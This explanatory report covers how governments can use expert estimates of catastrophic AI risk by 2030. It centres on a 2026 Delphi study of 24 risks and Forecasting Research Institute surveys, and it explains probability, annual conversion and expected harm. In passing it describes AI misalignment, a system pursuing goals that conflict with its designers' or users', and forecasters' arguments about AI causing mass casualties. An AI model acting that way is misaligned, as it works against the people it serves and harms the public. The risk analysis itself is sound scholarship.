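# Using expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk before 2030 in government policy

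## What a probability of catastrophe means and what a government can do with it

A probability of catastrophe is an estimate of how likely it is that harm above a stated size will occur before a stated date. Engineers and officials have used such figures for decades in flood protection and dam safety, where records of past events help them estimate the probabilities. Artificial intelligence has no comparable record, so researchers have turned to expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements, often as percentages.

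*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing each other's answers and reasons. The 272 experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming no further AI-specific mitigations. Other forecasters have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less. The two groups were answering different questions, so a government that wants to use either figure needs to know the question and assumptions behind it.

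### The five parts of an estimate

An estimate of this kind has five parts: the event, the severity threshold at which it counts as a catastrophe, the time horizon, the policy the forecaster assumes, and the people who answered. Public statements often leave some of these out. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites two examples in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Without a common time horizon and policy assumption, the two estimates can't be directly compared.

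A forecast needs to define its event carefully because different events can sound alike. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the collapse of civilisation from extinction. A disaster that kills billions is not extinction if some people survive it, so an argument for extinction must also explain what would kill the survivors. Small changes in wording can also shift estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would match people at work. The median dates differed by more than 69 years between questions about the "full automation of labor" and questions about machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

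The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much the threshold alone can change an answer. It reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions). The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population by the same date, the median expert gave 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A longer horizon also raises the estimate, which in the rapid case went from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100. "By 2030" meant within five years when the Delphi panel answered in the autumn of 2025, but that period gets shorter every month.

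Estimates also depend on assumptions about policy. Saeri and colleagues asked each question twice, once for a business-as-usual scenario with no further AI-specific mitigations and once for a pragmatic-mitigations scenario, in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5% in the first scenario and 12% in the second. It is a mistake to cite the higher figure as a forecast unless one also expects governments and companies to do nothing more.

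A survey's estimate also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience of an event at Harvard University with the AI researchers in a large 2023 survey. Both groups gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control over humanity's future. The median researcher gave 5%, while the median audience member, asked before the event began, chose the 40% to 60% band. The gap shows how much the choice of panel can affect a headline number. It does not measure what the researchers had overlooked, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk and the questions differed slightly in wording and answer format.

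Researchers must also summarize many answers in one number. The median is the middle answer when all are ranked by size, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. In that 2023 survey, the same 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Suppose five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 15.6%, because the one very high answer raises the mean but not the median. Neither is the correct summary in general. The median describes a typical expert. The mean is the natural choice for an official who cannot tell which expert is right and gives each equal weight, though a few extreme answers can change it greatly. Saeri and colleagues report means and the Forecasting Research Institute mostly medians, so some of the difference between their figures may come from how they summarize the answers.

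### Degrees of belief and observed frequencies

The percentages in the Delphi study are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes that something will happen. A hydrologist can use records of past water levels to estimate that a river has a 1% chance of flooding a town this year, but there is no comparable record of past AI catastrophes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains the classic way to define a degree of belief exactly, which is through betting. Your degree of belief in an event is *p* if *p* is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. An expert who answers "20%" regards 20 pence as the fair price of a ticket that pays £1 if a catastrophe occurs. Actually betting on a catastrophe is awkward because the winner may be unable to collect. The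 usual solution is to ask only what price the person considers fair, whether or not anyone places the bet.

The definition does limit which probabilities a person can consistently hold. Suppose an adviser gives 10% to one kind of catastrophe, 10% to another that cannot occur together with it, and only 15% to "one or the other". With tickets that pay £100, a bookmaker could buy the combined ticket from him for £15, sell him the two single tickets for £10 each, and keep £5 whatever happened. A person can rule out such guaranteed losses only if his probabilities obey the rules of probability. But beliefs can obey every rule and still be absurd, because nothing so far requires them to fit the facts.

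Calibration is one such tie. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the events to which she gives a 10% chance happen, about 70% of those to which she gives a 70% chance happen, and so on. Weather forecasters can be good at this because they make a forecast every day and learn the result the next morning. When such a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, it is reasonable to adopt her number. The Delphi panel hasn't shown that it is well calibrated, and Saeri and colleagues don't claim that it is. They write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

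Some thinkers reject such numbers altogether because they doubt that a unique event can have a probability. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) cites John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among these sceptics. The reply is that every event is unique in some respect, and its probability can be estimated from a reference class, the set of similar cases. The class is easy to find for a flood, but for the first AI catastrophe it could be industrial accidents, new weapons or earlier general-purpose technologies, and the estimate depends heavily on which is chosen. On the subjectivist view, as described in *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 2013), there is no "correct" probability in the world to check a belief against. Only a long run of forecasts can be checked against what happened, so a single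 forecast of 20% is not shown to be wrong if no catastrophe occurs.

### From a five-year chance to a yearly one

Regulators often state limits per year, while the AI estimates cover five years or more, so anyone who compares them has to convert. Let *q* be the chance of a catastrophe in any one year. If *q* is the same every year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of getting through *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. That must equal 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance over the whole period. Solving for *q* gives:

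*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

If the probability of a catastrophe over five years is 20% and the risk is the same each year, the annual probability is *q* = 1 − 0.8^(1/5), or about 4.4%. Dividing 20% by five gives 4%, which is slightly too low because the annual probability applies only if no catastrophe has happened in an earlier year.

| Chance over five years | Constant yearly chance |
|---|---|
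| 1% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 4.4% |

The same formula, used in reverse, produces the flood risk figures that local authorities give householders. Gwinnett County's *What Exactly Is a 100-Year Flood?* shows that a 1% yearly chance of flooding means a 26% chance of at least one flood over 30 years.

The weak point is the assumption that the yearly risk is constant, which is tolerable for river floods but doubtful for a technology that changes every few months. Yearly chances of 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 8.6% also compound to 20% over five years, but the risk in the fifth year is more than eight times the risk in the first. The 4.4% is an average over the period, so a government can compare it with a limit but can't use it as a forecast for any particular year.

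### What a government can do with the number

People who argue about AI policy rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. The Forecasting Research Institute's research director makes this case in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that participants in hearings and workshops assume the risks are big enough to matter but hardly ever say how big they think the risks are. If estimates are published, a minister can at least say that she is much more or much less worried than the panel, and explain why. A government can do five other things with an estimate.

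A government can use a probability of catastrophe to rank risks and decide which to address first. The usual measure is expected harm, the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of its harm. For example, a 1% chance of losing £100,000 and a 10% chance of losing £10,000 both have an expected loss of £1,000. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, as guidance for organisations to set priorities this way.

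A government can compare a probability estimate with a limit. *100-Year Flood* (Holmes and Dinicola, 2010) recounts that in the 1960s the United States government based its national flood insurance programme on the flood with a 1% chance of occurring each year, as a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. Federal flood maps still use this threshold, and FEMA's *What Are Flood Maps?* defines their high-risk zones as areas with a yearly flood chance of 1% or more. Safety regulators in other fields set tolerability limits, which are frequencies of harm above which they treat an activity as unacceptable whatever its benefits.

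A government can use a probability to work out how much a protective measure is worth. Suppose a flood would do $200,000 of damage to a house and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $2,000 a year. A barrier that halves the chance saves $1,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying at $600 a year but not at $1,500, at least for an owner who could afford the loss.

A government can decide in advance what it will do if the estimate reaches a certain level. A gardener might similarly decide in spring to cover the seedlings on any night when the forecast chance of frost is above 30%, so that she doesn't have to reconsider each night. For AI, the trigger may instead be a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability in a model at which safeguards should begin.

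A government can instead choose plans that do not depend on the probability estimate. A family keeps a torch, bottled water and a first-aid kit in the cupboard without first comparing the odds of a power cut and a burst water main. This approach suits deep uncertainty, where the people involved in a decision do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on them.

Some of these uses require much better estimates than others. If every expert on a panel overstates every probability threefold, the ranking stays the same, but a comparison with a fixed limit may give the wrong result. Pricing requires the most information, because the government needs to know the probability, the size of the harm, and how far the measure would reduce either. A trigger based on a forecast is of little use unless someone updates the forecast on a schedule. Karger offers as a model the Survey of Professional Forecasters,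 in which American economists have regularly updated their forecasts of inflation and growth since the 1960s.

### Why rare and severe risks fit ordinary policy badly

Most public policy improves by trial and error. A council changes a junction, counts the collisions for two years and changes it again. Rare catastrophes provide almost no such feedback. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the true chance of an AI catastrophe over five years is 20% and that it is 1%. A full five-year parliamentary term without a catastrophe has an 80% chance under the first estimate and a 99% chance under the second. If that happens, Bayes' rule implies that her confidence in the higher estimate should fall only from 50% to about 45%, which leaves her little better able to judge which estimate to trust.

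Slow feedback also makes it harder to find out who forecasts well over long periods. *Long range subjective probability* scores predictions that specialists made in 1988 and 1997 for a project of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The predictions were about changes in national borders and in countries' nuclear-power status, and some of the questions could not be fully resolved until 2022.

The other problem is that expected harm can depend mostly on the least likely outcome. Take a hypothetical hazard with a 90% chance of killing 50 people, a 9.9% chance of killing 5,000 and a 0.1% chance of killing 10 million. The expected toll is about 10,500 deaths, and the least likely outcome accounts for 95% of it. If the last probability is really 0.01%, the total drops to about 1,500. If it is 1%, the total passes 100,000. A cost-benefit calculation would depend almost entirely on whether the rare case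 has a chance of one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, which no record of ordinary years could settle.

Forecasters also lack a reliable way to produce such a figure. Karger concedes that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the results may be too high or too low. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which presented the 2022 tournament he discusses, one of the organisers wrote that the team had been surprised by how much the answer format changed the public's figures. The organiser expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

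## The 2026 Delphi study that ranked 24 AI risks

The Delphi study built on an earlier review that had sorted most of 1,725 documented AI risks from 74 frameworks into 24 categories, ranging from toxic content to AI-enabled weapons. A government can't tell from such a long list where to begin. Saeri and colleagues, whose core team works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, therefore asked a panel how much harm each category was likely to cause by 2030, who was most exposed to it, and who should deal with it.

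### Who answered the survey

The researchers recruited panel members by emailing people from a database of conference attendees and published authors, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a public sign-up form, and approaching others through professional networks. The response rate is known only for the emails and nominations. The team invited 826 people that way, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the final 272, the other 109 came through the public form or professional networks. Every panel member needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk.

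This selection may push the estimates up. The authors acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than colleagues who ignore the invitation. The panel also leans towards research. Of the members who named a type of employer, about 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations, while 12 people worked in government and nine at companies developing the most advanced AI. The 272 members came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe.

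The panel answered in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In September, each expert gave ratings and could add written reasons. Before the experts revised their ratings in October and November, the researchers showed them other members' comments, summaries of those comments and charts of the panel's answers. An AI model wrote some of the summaries. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds.

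Each expert rated the severity only of risks in which they claimed expertise. As a result, 163 experts rated the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 rated environmental harm. The rule kept out uninformed guesses, but specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. Because of the rule, the ranking also compares the views of partly different groups of people.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. The authors state that the bank had no influence on how they collected, analysed or reported the data. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that two of the bank's staff joined the panel, though two people among 272 could barely move most of the averages.

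### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, once for the business-as-usual scenario and once for the pragmatic-mitigations scenario. An expert who put 15 points on the top level estimated a 15% chance of a catastrophic outcome by autumn 2030. The researchers described each level in ten areas of harm, including physical harm and financial loss.

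| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion |

The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the global collapse of democracy or a worldwide loss of privacy. These thresholds are far from equal, since $100 billion is roughly $12 for each person alive. The study suggests that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. Each expert gave one set of points covering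 all the areas of harm, so a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome is not a 20% chance of a million deaths, and the study has no separate figure for deaths.

The experts' written comments in the study's supplement show another problem with the financial threshold. At least one participant applied it as a running total, writing in comments on fraud and on cyberattacks that the catastrophic level is $20 billion a year ($100 billion divided by five) and that losses already exceed it. On that reading, ordinary online fraud could pass the threshold through thousands of small thefts, and an official who pictured a single disaster would misunderstand what this expert had predicted.

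Participants also disagreed about whether to subtract benefits. One pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a year's pay of $100,000, the losses would total $100 billion even if society were better off overall. Another asked whether the researchers meant all the harm that follows from using AI or only the difference from what would have happened without it. This participant gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that is less accurate for some patients, so that fewer of them receive transplants. The formula does harm, but the alternative might be an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance would not cover.

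The authors originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after trying the survey on six experts, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one participant asked which level to choose for a loss in between. The authors accept that the gap is a flaw, but they decided that a sixth level would make the survey harder to answer without making it much more precise.

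### The main results

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by mean severity. To calculate it for one expert, number the levels from 1 to 5, multiply each number by the share of points on that level, and add up the results. An expert who puts 5, 10, 35, 30 and 20 points on the five levels has a mean severity of 3.5. The researchers then averaged across experts. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

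| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic outcome by 2030 | 95% interval | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 71 |

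"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" means that AI concentrates wealth and power among those who control it. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which involves repeatedly drawing random samples from the answers and recalculating the average. They show how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, but not whether the whole profession is too worried or too calm.

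Under pragmatic mitigations the panel gave lower figures for all 24 risks, but five stayed above 10%:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic outcome with pragmatic mitigations | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 84 |
| Environmental harm | 12% | 34 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 66 |
| Power centralisation | 11% | 80 |

All 24 risks stayed above 5%. The study uses 10% only as a reference level for comparing the risks, and warns that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. It also argues that regulators in other fields would consider a 10% chance intolerable.

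The 21.5% is an average probability, so it doesn't show how many experts hold a particular view. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) misread it in a headline saying that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. Every expert might have answered 21.5%, or most might have answered 5% and a minority 80%. The Delphi study does report that the experts differed sharply over how many points to put on the catastrophic level.

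### How much weight the ranking can bear

The evidence for the order of the top five risks is weak. Only 0.05 points of mean severity separate dangerous capabilities from false information. An expert would change her own mean severity for a risk by that much if she moved five of her 100 points up one level, such as from "substantial" to "severe". By comparison, pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap, even between dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and false information (8.9% to 18.1%). Overlapping intervals do not prove that two risks are equally likely to end in catastrophe, but a risk's position within the top five gives a government little reason to fund work on it before the others.

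The choice of measure also affects which risks make the top five. The panel gave AI misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users, about a 17% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual, compared with 12.8% for false information. Misalignment is still outside the top five, which includes false information, because the panel expected false information to do more harm at the middle levels of the scale. A ministry responsible for preventing catastrophes would do better to rank the risks by the chance of a catastrophic outcome.

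Mean severity also differs from expected harm, because averaging scores on the five-point scale gives every step equal weight. The step from "severe" to "catastrophic" can mean hundreds of billions of dollars, while the step from "negligible" to "minor" can mean only thousands. Suppose one hazard is certain to cost $1 billion ("severe"), and another has an even chance of costing $10 million ("substantial") or $1 trillion ("catastrophic"). Both have a mean severity of 4, but the expected loss is $1 billion for the first and about $500 billion for the second.

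The order was different when the researchers simply asked all 272 experts to choose the three risks that most concerned them over the next five years, whether or not they had expertise in them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (both 21.6%). "Loss of consensus reality" means that people no longer share a basic set of facts. Competitive dynamics and false information dropped out of the top five. Overreliance on AI was eighth by concern but only 20th by severity.

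The study suggests two explanations: experts may notice the most talked-about risks outside their own field, or they may care about things that the severity scale misses. The comments support the second. One expert described choosing risks that would be hard to reverse, including overreliance, over very likely risks that governments and companies would probably bring under control. Officials also need to know how reversible a harm is, which the severity ranking does not include.

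The categories overlap too. As the authors acknowledge, a terrorist's use of an AI system to help make a biological weapon could belong under "weapons and cyberattacks" or "dangerous capabilities". Some categories also cause others. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of a catastrophic outcome because it leads to unsafe releases and racing between developers. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because its worst effects already appear under other headings. Both approaches are reasonable, but they produce very different numbers, and the survey did not make the experts choose between them.

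The severity scale described harm to people, institutions and the environment, so the experts had no clear way to score risks to the welfare of AI systems. The study leaves this category out of its charts and warns against reading the category's low score as a judgement that the matter is unimportant.

The ranking is more useful for sorting risks into broad groups. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation are all near the top by severity, chance of catastrophe and general concern, and the estimated chance of catastrophe stays above 10% for all three with pragmatic mitigations. That is reasonable evidence that a government should plan for them, but it does not settle which should come first.

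### Why the probabilities cannot simply be combined

Combining the 18 separate figures into one overall chance of catastrophe requires an assumption about how the risks are related. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome and the risks were independent, meaning that one occurring would not change the chance of any other, the chance that none occurs would be 0.9 to the power of 18, or about 15%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be about 85%.

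The arithmetic is correct, but treating the risks as independent is not justified. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they expect the risks to be correlated. MIT's press release on GlobeNewswire, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), also warns against adding the figures together, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may affect one another.

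Correlation between the risks can greatly change the chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose all 18 risks depend on whether AI systems become much more powerful by 2030, and the chance of this is 50%. If they do, each risk independently has a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If they don't, none of the catastrophes can happen. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now about 49%. If all 18 categories described the same disaster, that chance would be 10%.

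| Assumption about 18 risks at 10% each | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All independent | 85% |
| All depend on one uncertain development, as above | 49% |
| All describe the same disaster | 10% |

If dangerous capabilities have a 21.5% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome, as the panel estimated, then the chance of at least one AI catastrophe is 21.5% or more. Researchers would have to ask the experts directly to find out how much higher they think it is.

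### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. Vulnerability meant how much a group depends on AI or comes into contact with it, and how badly it would suffer if things went wrong. The experts judged AI users and "affected stakeholders" the most vulnerable, with median scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. An affected stakeholder might be someone who has never used an AI system but whose bank uses one to refuse them a loan.

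For most risks, developers of general-purpose AI received a median responsibility score of 4 or 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Affected stakeholders usually scored 2 or 3. Companies that provide computing power and data scored low on vulnerability and comparatively low on responsibility, although some participants objected that these companies decide which models and safety tools their customers can easily use.

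Saeri and colleagues point out that other industries have the same split. Passengers suffer most in a plane crash, but engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing it. Binding standards and legal liability give them reasons to protect everyone else. They argue that such arrangements for AI are new or missing. A developer that delays a release to make it safer bears the loss itself, while the benefit goes mostly to other people, so competition pushes developers to take too little care.

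*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's results page for the study, concludes from this that voluntary action by developers is insufficient and that AI needs enforceable rules. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the economic argument about competition. The survey shows only that the experts consider developers and governments responsible. It included no question comparing regulation with voluntary commitments, legal liability or insurance.

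The responsibility scores are also hard to interpret because each combines who ought to act, who is able to act, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. One expert rated governments and regulators as only "minimally responsible" for AI-enabled fraud, reasoning that a judge is not responsible for the crimes that come before the court. Another expert with the same view of what governments should do might have given them the top score because of their duty to make and enforce the law. The authors accept that much of the disagreement is about values, so more evidence would not resolve it.

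Agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale. A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and a majority matched it exactly (over 60% according to the main text, over 50% according to the supplement). Of the vulnerability ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this test, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Andrew Gamino-Cheong, co-founder of the company Trustible and one of the study's listed authors, said in TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* that the consensus on this gap was one of the study's biggest takeaways.

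The experts also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy. They placed information, which includes media, telecommunications and data processing, among the most vulnerable, along with national security and finance. Governments may find these ratings easier to use than the ranking of risks because most already have a department or regulator for each sector, but the ratings do not show which protections would help.

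### What the panel did not judge

The most important limitation for policy is that Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations work or what they cost. They note that their priorities reflect perceived danger, not a comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose two risks would do equal harm, and a government can spend the same sum to reduce the probability of one from 20% to 19% or the other from 8% to 4%. The money would do four times as much good if spent on the less likely risk, even though the more likely one ranks higher.

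With pragmatic mitigations, the average for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, while the average for power centralisation fell by about two-fifths, from 18% to 11%. The survey's definition of pragmatic mitigations named no specific policies, and the experts imagined very different ones. The results are therefore weak evidence of what mitigation can achieve, or of whether a race between developers is easier to control than the concentration of power.

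For misalignment, one expert attributed much of the improvement to slower AI progress and to rules forcing laboratories to adopt basic internal security. For loss of human agency, another had in mind modest steps such as labels showing where content came from and screens offering users a choice. A participant who commented on overreliance objected to requiring that measures be cost-effective, arguing that nuclear operators do not cut safety to save money. The paper says the description was kept short on purpose, because experts given a specific figure, such as a share of national income, might have fixed on it even though its practical meaning was unclear. It concedes that the short description makes the two scenarios harder to compare.

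Even if every expert had imagined the same policies, the size of a fall in estimated risk would be hard to explain. The study gives three possible reasons why the estimates for the most dangerous risks fell furthest: mitigation may work better against them, some of it may already be under way, or a high figure may have more room to fall. The data cannot separate these explanations. The study proposes another Delphi study in which experts would rate how effective and practical individual mitigations are.

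The study has drawn little public criticism. The team's announcement, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, has no comments on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. The most specific objections come from the participants' comments and from the team itself. The team stresses that it chose specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate predictions, because distinguishing between 24 technical risks takes specialist knowledge. It acknowledges that the estimates may be less well calibrated as a result, and that in earlier studies subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

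## Forecasting panels and why their numbers differ

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has run two large exercises that asked about an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. The median estimates for 2030 range from 0.01% to 1%, while the Delphi panel gave 18 of its 24 risks a probability above 10%. Much of the gap comes from what each survey counted as a catastrophe, and some comes from who was asked and how they had to answer.

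### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. The institute put 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change to 169 superforecasters and specialists, who worked partly in teams and could win prizes for good written explanations. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years:

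| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' median estimate was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but less than six times for 2100. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures are not current forecasts.

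In the team discussions, the sceptics made mostly practical arguments. They said that killing people on that scale would be very hard to organise, that people would defend themselves, and that nobody would put an AI system in charge of critical infrastructure because the danger would be obvious. The more worried participants replied that there were many possible routes, including biological weapons and attacks on supply chains, and that an AI system might need to succeed only once. They also expected people to hand over critical systems because AI would run them more efficiently.

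Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when those views won't be tested soon. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

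A lack of engagement between the two sides does not seem to explain their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a follow-up that tested this with 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses this century. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments. The concerned group still put the risk at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The institute also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. The best one would close only about one percentage point of the gap, on average.

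The groups were closer on other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a set of very bad outcomes, including extinction, within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. This difference in timing matters a great deal for an estimate that ends in 2030, but much less for deciding whether to start work on protections that take decades to build.

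### The 2026 expert panel

The institute now repeatedly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A LEAP median is therefore the midpoint of a wide spread of views, most of them tentative.

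In the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute kept the tournament's threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years, but asked experts about two scenarios. If AI progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe by that year a 0.08% chance. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median was 1%. In its summary, the institute says that rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold. That is true of its figures for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

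Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress is riskier because governments and societies have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The 1% figure may be low partly because the rapid scenario describes what AI can do by 2030, which leaves little time for a catastrophe before the end of that year.

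Each figure applies to only one scenario, so an official who wants an overall forecast has to weight each figure by the probability of its scenario. If she thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress, the overall chance of catastrophe by 2030 is 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.08%, or about 0.3%. An earlier question from the Forecasting Research Institute might have supplied the weights, but it asked forecasters to predict how panel members would later judge the pace of progress, which is different from asking how likely each pace is. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*.

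Respondents in the same wave also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Assuming such an event happens by 2050, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035 and a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031.

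### Comparing the panel with the Delphi study

The answers about the smaller event give a rough estimate of its chance by 2031, which can be compared with the Delphi estimates. Experts put the chance of the event by 2050 at 62%, and superforecasters put it at 70%. Multiplying these figures by the one-in-four chance that such an event would come by 2031 gives about 16% for experts and about 18% for superforecasters.

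This calculation has two weaknesses. First, the institute's sentence about 2031 could mean an unconditional 25% chance, although the lower reading seems more likely because the previous sentence gives the date on the assumption that the event occurs. Second, multiplying two medians does not necessarily give the median of the forecasters' individual products. Suppose three forecasters give the event a 40%, 62% and 90% chance by 2050, and think that 60%, 10% and 25% of that chance falls before 2031. The medians are 62% and 25%, which multiply to 15.5%. But the forecasters' own chances for the period before 2031 are 24%, 6.2% and 22.5%, with a median of 22.5%. Calculating the size of this error for LEAP would require the individual answers.

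| Survey and outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament: AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 | 0.01% (superforecasters), 0.35% (AI experts) |
| LEAP: AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress), 1% (rapid progress) |
| LEAP: AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | about 16% (experts), about 18% (superforecasters) |
| Delphi: catastrophic outcome from dangerous capabilities | autumn 2030 | 21.5% |

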